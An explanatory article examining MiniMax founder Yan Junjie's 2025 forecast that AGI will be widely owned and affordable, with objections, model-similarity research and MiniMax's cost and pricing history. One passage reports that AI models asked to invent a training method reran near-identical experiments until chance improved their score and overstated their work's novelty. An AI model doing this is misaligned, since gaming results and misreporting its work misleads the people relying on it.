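# Yan Junjie's July 2025 forecast that AGI will have many owners and be widely affordable

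## The speech of 26 July 2025 and its reasoning

Yan Junjie is the founder and chief executive of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models for text, video, speech and music. On 26 July 2025, Yan gave a keynote speech, "Everyone's AI", at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Yan forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, that no single organisation will monopolise AI, and that falling costs will bring AI within everyone's reach. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Yan did not define the term in the speech or say when AGI would arrive.

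Yan worked in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, and was a vice-president at the Chinese company SenseTime before he started MiniMax around the beginning of 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Part of his motive came from his grandfather, who wanted to write a memoir but could not type, and no AI system could then help him, according to 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview. The conference was a state occasion as well as a trade event. Premier Li Qiang gave a keynote at the opening to more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). The official theme was "Global Solidarity in the AI Era", according to He's *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (2025).

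A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers it learns from data during training. Many recent models use only some of these, the active parameters, for each token. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and companies meter and price model use by the token. Training cost is what a company pays to produce one model, excluding its other research spending. Inference cost is what it pays to run the finished model, as distinct from the price it charges customers. Both depend on compute, the chips and processing time available. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone may download and run it. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service.

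### "Definitely" or "we believe"

The published accounts of the speech differ on how sure Yan was. MiniMax's English text (2025), headed "Full Keynote Transcript", says "We believe AGI will become a reality", and the next paragraph begins "If AGI is achieved". Press reports were firmer. TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) quotes Yan as saying "AGI will definitely be realized", and GMT8 Press' *MiniMax founder Yan Junjie* (2025), published on the day of the speech, has "will surely be achieved". Both summaries may be based on a single Chinese report, but the most likely explanation is that Yan used the stronger wording on stage and MiniMax softened it in English.

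A second difference is whether Yan was making a forecast or expressing a wish, which later events cannot prove false. In TMTPost's version, AGI "will serve the broader public". In MiniMax's version, it "must serve the many, not the few" and "should belong to all of us". Yan's later remarks mostly fit MiniMax's version. In the interview that 字母榜 reported in November 2026, Yan called AGI too important to belong to any one company, country or organisation, and argued that the users, developers and researchers who help improve models should share in what the models can do. Yan also said that MiniMax intends to keep releasing its models openly until AGI arrives, which leaves open what the company would do with AGI itself.

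Yan extrapolated from recent progress in AI to predict that AGI would arrive. According to MiniMax's text, AI already supported or generated over 70% of the company's code and 90% of its data analysis, so each model was helping to build the next. People who had labelled training data by hand now supervised the models' reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results, was working well in settings with clear goals, such as programming tools and games. Yan concluded that "the ceiling is nowhere in sight". These trends are a reason to expect more progress, but they don't show how much progress AGI requires.

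### Three reasons against monopoly

Yan then asked whether such fast progress would leave AI in one company's hands. He answered that it would not, and that the future would be "pluralistic". Later writers would call this multipolar, meaning that several independent organisations supply AI at or near the best level.

One reason was that companies have different "alignment objectives" for their models. Yan used the term for the behaviour a company trains its model towards, such as reliable coding or warm conversation, whereas in AI safety research alignment usually means getting a system to do what people intend. A company that wants a dependable programmer will reward different answers in training from one that wants a sympathetic companion, so their models will differ. Yan expected the differences to last because these aims reflect each organisation's own values. MiniMax still held this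 view in 2026, when its vice-president Xue (2026), in *SHF2026|Mars Xue*, compared frontier models to people with different personalities.

Yan also pointed to multi-agent systems, which divide a job among several specialised models and tools. A program for making advertisements might use one model to write the script, another to generate the video and a third to check the result. The owner of the best script-writing model would then control one component, which the program's maker could replace.

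Finally, Yan said that many of the most creative AI systems now came from the open-source community, which was catching up fast, though closed models might still perform best. "Open source" is a loose term, because a developer can publish a model's weights and keep the code and training data private, according to the glossary to *Invest in Progress*, a podcast by the investment trust Scottish Mortgage. The weights matter most for the question of monopoly. If customers can run a model nearly as good as the best on their own machines, the owner of the best one cannot easily cut them off, or charge much more than the difference in quality is worth to them.

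Yan's three reasons would prevent different things. Good open-weight models limit what a leading company can do to its customers, even if that company stays ahead for years. Differences in training aims would keep several companies in business, but each might still dominate its own field, with one selling nearly all the coding models and another nearly all the AI companions. Yan did not quantify any of these effects.

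### The cost argument

Yan's argument about cost begins with speed. A computer has to process a model's active parameters to produce each token, so a model with more of them answers more slowly on the same chips. Yan said that people stop using slow models, so developers look for a balance between size and intelligence. According to MiniMax's text, model sizes used to grow about as fast as chip performance, which doubled roughly every 18 months. They had hardly grown in the year and a half before the speech, although companies had more compute.

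According to Yan, most of the extra compute went into research. Companies were running more experiments, while the cost of training any single model had not risen much. Because research also depends on well-designed experiments, strong teams and good ideas, Yan concluded that the gap between companies with huge amounts of compute and companies with less was narrowing. This is in effect a fourth argument against monopoly, though Yan presented it as part of the case about cost. It is also the argument closest to MiniMax's own position. 字母榜 reported that in the 2026 interview Yan described compute as a constant constraint, above all for a Chinese AI company. The argument depends on how far skill can replace chips. A company with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many experiments of a given size, so a smaller rival has to choose its experiments much better to keep up, and the larger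 company may have good researchers too.

Yan expected the cost of training one model to stay roughly level, but the accounts again differ on why. TMTPost's reason is "Model size scales with chip speed". The number of calculations in a training run is roughly six times the active parameters times the tokens of training text, so a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Doubling the parameters doubles that figure, but chips that are twice as fast finish in the same number of hours, so the cost stays flat if the amount of text and the hourly price of a chip do not change. In MiniMax's version, however, model sizes were no longer growing as fast as chip speeds. On the same assumptions, the cost of a training run should have fallen, unless developers were training on more data or adding more reinforcement learning. Yan's forecast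 of a level cost is compatible with either account.

Yan said the cost of inference for leading models had dropped "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold, in the past year and could drop tenfold again in the next year or two. TechNode's *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025) reports the same range and names better system optimisation and algorithms as the causes. It also reports that in China's price war, custom AI projects that had sold for over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in 2023 were on offer for as little as 200,000 yuan ($28,000). Cost and price need separate treatment because this fiftyfold fall in price does not show how much the sellers' costs had fallen and how much profit they were giving up to win customers.

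Yan cautioned that cheaper tokens do not necessarily mean a smaller bill. A year earlier, a chatbot conversation might have used a few thousand tokens, whereas a single interaction with an agent, a model that plans and carries out a task, could now use millions. Suppose the cost of tokens falls tenfold, from $10 to $1 per million, while an interaction grows from 5,000 tokens to 2,000,000. The interaction uses 400 times as many tokens, so its cost rises 40-fold, from 5 cents to $2. To bring it back to 5 cents, the cost per token would have to fall 400-fold from its original level, which is more than two successive tenfold drops.

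Whether $2 is expensive depends on what the agent does for that price. Yan gave the example of a high-quality video of the toy character Labubu, which used to take up to two months and a large budget. MiniMax's video model Hailuo could produce one within a day for a fraction of the money. Someone who would otherwise have paid an animation studio is far better off, but a person who used to spend a few cents on a chatbot and now needs an agent to keep up with colleagues is paying more.

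### Four claims and what would count against them

The speech contains four forecasts: AGI will come, nobody will monopolise AI, costs will fall, and access will be wide. Some of these could come true without the others. For example, a monopolist could sell AI cheaply to the whole world, or five competing companies could all charge more than most people can afford.

The claim that AGI will come is the hardest to refute because it has no date, so no number of years without AGI can prove it wrong. A long halt in progress well short of human ability, despite continued investment, would count against it.

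Yan's forecast of "no monopoly" would be wrong if one organisation supplied AI that nobody else could come close to matching and customers had no adequate substitute, but it would still hold in a market with two suppliers. At the same conference a year earlier, according to Wen, in *WAIC a conversation with Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax*, Yan predicted that only five large-model companies would remain in the world, and that established internet companies might outweigh AI start-ups by as much as nine to one. In 2026 Xue expected slightly more frontier developers, "a high single-digit number", and ruled out a market of one or two, but added that the number was shrinking and that few newcomers were likely. So when Yan spoke in 2025 of AI "shared and advanced by many", he cannot have meant only many makers of frontier models, and the "many" has to include the people who use and adapt the models.

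The forecast of lower cost is the easiest to test because it has a size and a deadline. "The next year or two" runs to July 2027, so a fall of less than tenfold before then does not refute it. The term "leading models" is ambiguous, since it could mean models as good as the leaders of July 2025 or whichever models lead when someone checks. The difference matters because the cost of a fixed level of ability can fall sharply while the newest and best model stays as expensive to run as its predecessor. Outsiders also see prices far more often than costs, which makes the forecast harder to check. The companion forecast, that training one model will not cost significantly more, has no number or date, but a several-fold rise would plainly contradict it.

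Yan was vague about access, saying only that AI would become "increasingly accessible" and its cost "more manageable". Yan named no price, no share of the world's population and no minimum quality. It would count against the claim if, over the long term, most people could afford only models much weaker than the best, or companies or governments refused to offer the public the best models at any price. The first could happen even if the cost forecast came true, for the reason given in the 40-fold example.

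### Later definitions of AGI

Yan did not use MiniMax's existing definition of AGI in the speech. Xue says that from its founding the company understood AGI as an agent able to pass "generalized Turing Tests". A machine passes the original Turing test if a judge exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. The generalised version extends this to images, video and sound, which is why MiniMax developed models for all of them from the start.

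Yan has since proposed two other tests for AGI. *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Yan told the podcaster Luo Yonghao that AGI will have arrived when AI contributes 2% of GDP, and that this might happen in two to three years, between December 2027 and December 2028. The July forecast had given no date. The following month, Yan said in a *Global Times* interview that AI's contribution to GDP had not yet reached the expected scale (杨, *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*). By November 2026, Yan was instead saying that AGI means that AI can develop new theories and that new scientific breakthroughs "mostly depend on AI", in the wording of Scottish Mortgage's glossary. Yan gave no date for this test.

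One test could be met in a year when the other is not. Whether AI reaches 2% of GDP depends on how quickly businesses adopt it, and on whether economists count only AI companies' sales or also their customers' extra output. Useful but limited systems might reach that share if they were used widely enough. A few very capable models could make scientific breakthroughs long before they added much to national income. Others in the industry have not waited for either test to be met before speaking of AGI as having arrived. 范 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to the AGI era when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

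## Reactions and objections to the argument

The first press reports mostly summarised Yan's speech. TechNode led with the tenfold fall in inference cost, and TMTPost with his claim that AGI is certain. *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (Zhang, 2025) repeated MiniMax's figures for code and data analysis but left out the forecast about monopoly. None of these reports questioned Yan's reasoning.

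*WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), an article in a Chinese trade newspaper, quotes a step in Yan's argument that MiniMax's English text lacks. Yan said that AI will certainly be in the hands of several companies or organisations, and that if so, it will certainly become more accessible and its cost very controllable. This inference from the absence of a monopoly to wide access is only partly right. Competition pushes prices down towards cost and gives sellers a reason to look for savings, but a model that is expensive to run will be expensive to use however many companies sell it.

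MiniMax stood to gain if people believed the forecast. A company that competes on price needs customers to think a cheap model is good enough and investors to think the giants will not take the whole market. Five weeks before the speech, MiniMax had promoted its M1 model as 200 times cheaper to train than OpenAI's GPT-4, a claim that outside developers had not yet confirmed, according to Fortune's *China's MiniMax M1 AI model 200x less expensive to train* (2025). The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises intelligence too cheap to meter* reports that a later model, M2.5, cost a tenth to a twentieth as much as comparable American ones, by MiniMax's figures. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026 and ended the day worth more than HK$100 billion ($12.8 billion), according to Turing Post. MiniMax's stake in the forecast is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company,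 though it doesn't make Yan wrong.

### Other speakers at the conference

Premier Li Qiang was more worried about concentration than Yan was. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Sobhan (2025) in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*. Engadget's *China calls for the creation of a global AI organization* reports the same phrase and also quotes Li on "technological monopolies". Geopolitechs's (2025) English summary of the speech contains neither expression. There, Li calls AI a public good and asks for "equal access to intelligence", which is the same position in milder words.

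Li thought governments would have to act to prevent concentration, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization for this purpose, whereas Yan expected technology and the market to prevent it. Li also listed obstacles, including a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent, according to Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, which MiniMax's text of Yan's speech does not mention.

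According to Song and Chen, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said that AI technology was already in the hands of a few countries and companies, and that the world had to make sure everyone shared in the benefits. Yan could still be right that no single company will monopolize AGI, since Yao described control by several. They differ more on access, which Yan expected to widen as costs fell and Yao thought would take international effort.

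Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that China's leading models were open, often with published weights, while most of the leading American ones were closed. If so, Yan's argument from open-weight models depends heavily on what a few Chinese companies decide to publish.

According to Geopolitechs, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, asked how people could stay in control of AI more intelligent than themselves, and compared building it to raising a tiger cub. Yan's forecast does not address this problem. Having several owners does not make any one system safer, and it may make a dangerous technology harder to stop, because every owner would have to agree. Hinton said that if one country gave up AI, the others would not.

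### How different are the companies' models?

Yan's first reason for expecting no monopoly was that companies train their models towards different behaviour, reflecting each organisation's values. But nothing prevents one company from training both a stern programming assistant and a warm companion chatbot. By June 2025, MiniMax itself offered a chat assistant, the video generator Hailuo and the avatar app Talkie, according to Fortune. Different aims would keep several owners in business only if a company that was good at making one kind of model was bad at making the others.

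There is also evidence that rival companies' models differ less than Yan suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On Hugging Face, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

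More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, having the same maker raised the rate of matching errors by only about two percentage points. The same analysis estimated that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. On Hugging Face, the two effects were closer in size, with a shared maker adding about seven points and high accuracy about five.

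Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each employer picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. If 20 employers judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. In the simulation, around 20% got none, though some employers will have picked the same model. A person can therefore get much the same answer everywhere even in a market with many suppliers.

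These results are a limited test of Yan's claim. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts. And an exam does not measure warmth or imagination, which were among the differences Yan had in mind.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, came closer to those qualities. They gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They then used software to convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 the maximum. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average score for any two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Comparing answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with those from OpenAI's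 GPT-4o gave an average of 0.81. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

However, two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score as much more similar than random pairs even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, which they take to be the original study's threshold for convergence. Much of the similarity thus comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study included human answers for comparison.

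Schaeffer and colleagues still found strong agreement when they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions made answers more diverse. The companies' models seem to give similar answers by default, though users can partly override this.

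Similarity between models weakens Yan's reason more than his conclusion. If two companies' models are nearly interchangeable, customers can switch when one raises its price, so neither can behave like a monopolist. Similarity would favour a monopoly only if one model became clearly better at almost everything, because the others would then have no speciality to attract customers.

### Teams of agents from one supplier

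Yan's second reason was that AI systems increasingly combine several specialised models. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), makes a fuller case for this. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market develops for specialised agents that pass work to one another, sometimes with one agent coordinating the rest. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may appear in such a network before any single model has it, and they call this "patchwork AGI". No one would own the whole network if its agents had different owners.

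But the agents could share an owner. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one model, which would make them less likely to pursue conflicting goals.

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of many agents sharing a task while a single company supplies them all. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Anthropic's agents rewrote a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model did this in September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. They took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In November, Anthropic had 1,000 agents repeat the job with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and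 they finished in 30 hours. One agent led the other 999 and no human directed them, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*.

A mathematical proof is an unusual job because Lean catches the errors, so there is less need to check the work with another company's model. Someone making an advertisement may still want one firm's video model and another's script-writing model. Even then, the coordinating agent's owner can choose which models get the work, and could favour its own. Yan is probably right that systems will have many parts, but that is little evidence of who will own them.

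### When AI helps to build AI

The most serious objection to the forecast that AGI will have many owners comes from Yan's own remark that as MiniMax's models improve, "they help us build even better models in return". If that is true of every company, the one with the best model gets the most help, and its advantage may compound.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months ahead. Suppose also that the first doubling of a model's ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 12 months, the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and after 21 months, about 2.8 times. The rival still reaches every level six months after the leader, but the gap in ability widens because models improve more in each six-month period. If the leader's better model also lets it move along the path faster than the rival, the delay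 grows too.

Hinton pointed out that copies of one neural network running on different machines can pool what they learn by sharing their parameters, which people cannot do with their brains. This could also increase a company's lead, because the company with the most copies at work would have the most experience to pool. Hinton did not apply the idea to competition between companies.

Yan would presumably reply that good ideas and well-designed experiments were narrowing the gap. But if AI itself begins to supply the ideas and design the experiments, the company with the best AI will have more of what Yan expected to help smaller companies catch up.

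The lead would end in monopoly only if the leader also kept its best model from rivals, who could otherwise rent it to speed up their own research. Companies can use their models before customers can, as Anthropic did with an early version of Fable 5.2, but how long a company could hold one back depends on its finances.

Low (2025), in *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, written two months before Yan's speech, argues that a single company could not pull ahead on its own for long. Low was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one American company does so by using AI to do its research. Such a company would spend more than it earned, so it would need money from new investors and computing capacity from partners, and both groups could influence its decisions. To earn more, it would have to serve customers, using chips that it could otherwise use for research. It would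 also need other firms to adapt its models to how businesses work. Low accepts that these constraints increasingly break down once AI far exceeds human ability.

Low's argument shows more convincingly that a leader would have to share power than that it would have rivals. Investors might be happy to own a monopoly, and customers can come to depend on one even if it also needs them. Low expects competition to hold down the price of AI workers, but this assumes that competitors remain close behind, which is the point in dispute. Low's point about the need to serve customers is stronger, because serving them slows the compounding of the leader's advantage and gives others time to catch up.

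A different reply is patchwork AGI, in which general ability emerges from a market and no single company gets there first. This is most plausible while individual agents are limited, because a more capable agent has less need for a network of specialists. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR.

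Experiments can partly settle whether AI can yet do research well enough for a lead to compound. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by the research group Epoch AI, which asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In their technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the researchers' paper.

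Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% at equal training time, because its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report (Owen 2026), which Owen and Bye count as a failure to improve. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated the novelty of their work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper but also fell short of its result, so carrying out a known idea was evidently hard for them as well.

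Epoch AI's experiment is good evidence that a company could not have handed its research over to these models in 2026 and left its rivals behind. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress when success is easy to check, but not yet on open-ended research. Still, the experiment covered only one invention, and the standard was high. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, so many human teams with the same budget would probably have fallen short too.

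The objection also requires much less than full automation. A lead can compound if AI only makes the leader's human researchers faster than everyone else's, for instance by writing code and running experiments. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on the coding and optimisation tasks they tested, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Rivals can rent those models too, so AI assistance favours the leader only to the extent that its private models are better than the ones on sale.

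## Costs and model sizes from 2025 to December 2026

Yan's claims about cost are easier to check than his claims about monopoly, because MiniMax publishes the sizes of its models and charges for their use by the token. The table covers its main language models since June 2025. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, before discounts.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input price | Output price |
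|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | free trial | free trial |
| M2 series, including M2.5 (February 2026) | from October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | about $0.30 | about $1.20 |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | $0.80 | $3.10 |

### From M1 to M3

MiniMax's claim that M1 was 200 times cheaper to train than GPT-4 rests on $534,700 in computing costs. Sternlicht (2025), in *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, compared this with an estimated $100 million or more for OpenAI's model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company's technical paper, reports that the $534,700 covered only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out to about $2 per chip per hour.

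Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax had trained an older model of its own on another 7.5 trillion tokens. At six calculations per active parameter per token, this took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, this training would have cost around $3 million at the same rent, more than five times the cost of the reinforcement learning. Training the older model in the first place cost still more. M1 was probably still cheap, but the 200-fold figure compares one stage of its training with all of a rival's.

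MiniMax also designed M1 to be cheap to run. Attention lets a language model use the earlier text, or context, when it processes each new token. With full attention, the model compares the new token with every earlier one, so doubling the context doubles this work for each token. M1 replaced full attention in seven of every eight layers with a method that keeps a running summary of the context and needs less computation. MiniMax calculated that M1 needed a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

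MiniMax dropped this method in the M2 series. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the cheaper attention had seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The researchers also tried limiting some layers to nearby text, and the score on one long-document test fell from 90 to 72. They returned to full attention and saved money by shrinking the active part of the model to about a fifth the size of M1's.

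With M3, MiniMax returned to a form of attention that needs less computation, this time sparse attention. A small index scores blocks of the earlier text for relevance, and the model then reads only the highest-scoring blocks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this cut attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 in a test model with 109 billion parameters, at a context of a million tokens. The paper also reports that the method is still weak at retrieving details from long texts. In its release post for M3, MiniMax said that the model's total computation per token at a million tokens was a twentieth of the previous generation's. However, the M2 series could read only 192,000 tokens, and the saving is smaller on shorter texts.

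### The June 2026 price rise

MiniMax raised its prices on 1 June 2026, the day it released M3, so customers did not get a twentyfold price cut. According to *MiniMax的黑色6月* (青风, 2026), the price for software developers doubled from 2.1 to 4.2 yuan per million input tokens and from 8.4 to 16.8 yuan per million output tokens. MiniMax also raised its cheapest monthly subscription from 29 to 49 yuan and began charging subscribers by the token instead of by the request. Many found out only when they logged in. One user calculated that 3 to 5 billion tokens a month, which used to cost 49 yuan, would now cost about 175, a rise of 257%. Another complained that a week's allowance now ran out in two or three days.

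The timing made it worse, because ten days earlier DeepSeek had permanently cut the price of its V4 Pro model to 3 yuan for input and 6 yuan for output, and Xiaomi had followed with cuts of up to 99%. MiniMax apologised the same evening and offered compensation the next day, including larger weekly allowances. In its *Token Plan Migration Guide*, MiniMax promises existing subscribers that it will not reduce their use of the older M2.7 model and will tell them about future changes in advance.

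Discounts offset part of the increase for developers at first. *MiniMax-M3 Launch* (2026), a page from the reseller APIYI, lists M3 at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output until 8 June, half the official price. Tencent's cloud service then halved its M3 prices from 15 June, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯云：下调MiniMax-M3、Hy-MT2-Pro模型价格* (2026).

The first user's figures also suggest that the old subscriptions were priced far too low to last. At the developer price of 2.1 yuan per million tokens, 3 billion input tokens would have cost 6,300 yuan, more than a hundred times the 49-yuan fee. The real gap was smaller, because coding agents resend much of the same text and providers charge less for repeated text. Even so, readers can infer very little from such a subscription price about what the model cost to run.

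### How M4 runs a larger model

M4 has more than six times as many parameters as M3 and nearly three times as many active ones, but its price is only about a third higher. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) gives the price as $0.80 for input and $3.10 for output. MiniMax (2026) attributes M4's efficiency largely to how the model stores and reads its context.

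As a model processes text, it saves numerical data about each token so that it doesn't have to process the token again. This data is normally kept next to the processor in high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is scarce, especially in China. M4's version of sparse attention uses a quarter as much of this memory per token as the previous version. A second system moves most of the data to solid-state drives (SSDs), the kind of storage found in laptops, and keeps only the most-used blocks in fast memory. SSDs are slower, so the software predicts which blocks the next layer will need and fetches them while the current layer is calculating. MiniMax reports that the new attention mechanism lets the model process a prompt about 4.5 times as fast as before and generate text 8 times as fast.

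MiniMax also reports that M4 on a Huawei chip produces three times as many tokens as Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300, when both write at 100 tokens a second. But the comparison changes both the model and the chip, and the Kimi figures come from another company's tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from M4's design.

爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) described M4 as a flagship model for the price of a lightweight one. But on 6 December, Yan said that some people complain M4 is good but too expensive (陈, 2026, *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利*). Both reactions are reasonable, because M4 is cheap for its size but costs about 2.6 times as much per token as the M2 series did.

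Yan's answer was a better harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by deciding what text to send it and when. He said it would reduce the cost of running frontier models and that MiniMax would soon publish it. The saving could be large because M4's price for repeated input is $0.05 per million tokens. An agent that reads 3 billion tokens a month would cost $2,400 at the full input price and $150 if all of that text qualified for the discount.

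MiniMax says it plans to make its models capable enough to handle complex tasks, then improve their efficiency so that more people can afford them, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. It does not aim to make each new model cheaper than the last.

### Has inference become ten times cheaper?

The answer depends on whether "inference cost for leading models" means the cost of a fixed level of ability, the price per token of whichever model is best, or the cost of a whole task.

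The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than Yan predicted. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different dates, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

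Estimates vary widely with the test and the period. Earlier work cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the fall at about thirtyfold in the year to August 2026. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a new level of ability drops fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, but only half as fast two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

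If prices kept falling 13-fold a year after Yan's speech, a given level of ability was more than 30 times cheaper by December 2026, and the tenfold fall he forecast came well before his deadline of July 2027. His forecast was cautious, since prices had already been falling faster than that.

The token price of the best models has not fallen in the same way. When Yan spoke, o3 cost $8 per million output tokens, after a recent 80% cut. A tenfold fall from there would have brought the price to 80 cents, but by early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $14, according to the website Live in the Future. That comparison covers only about half a year and one company, but the price of MiniMax's own flagship also kept rising until December. If Yan meant that the newest leading model would cost a tenth as much per token, nothing so far suggests that he was right.

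Comparing token prices can be misleading, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore calculates the average cost of a task in its main set of tests. 范 reports that in September 2026 this was $8.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, about $2 for three leading Chinese models, $0.67 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.51 for M3. For users whose work M3 could handle, it cost about a seventeenth as much as Fable 5.

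These figures are for one month, so they can't show whether tasks have become cheaper. CatalystNeuro's thirtyfold estimate uses the same company's cost per task, which suggests that Yan was right about tasks that a 2025 model could do. Tasks that only the newest models can do have no earlier price for comparison. Customers who move from short chats to long agent tasks can still pay more overall, as in the 40-fold example.

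### Who pays for the low prices

Yan's forecast was about cost, while most of this evidence is about prices. Cost is hard to state as a single figure because it varies with hardware and speed. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · 每美元性能* gives estimates of what it costs to run M3 on different hardware. On Nvidia's GB300, a million tokens cost about $0.06 if each user receives 101 tokens a second, and $0.38 at 260 tokens a second. On the older H200, they cost $0.29 and $0.89 at the same speeds. The highest of these costs is about 15 times the lowest for the same model, a bigger difference than the fall Yan predicted.

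MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million and a gross profit of $20.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Its direct costs were therefore $95.8 million, or 82 cents for every dollar of revenue. On average, customers paid more than the direct cost of serving them, though some subscribers may have paid much less than that cost.

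MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in those six months, according to 范, and its adjusted loss was $293 million. Customers' payments go toward running the models, and investors are in effect paying to develop them.

MiniMax's gross margin also fell, from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 18% in the first half of 2026, based on the half-year figures combined with those in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This may help explain the June price rise.

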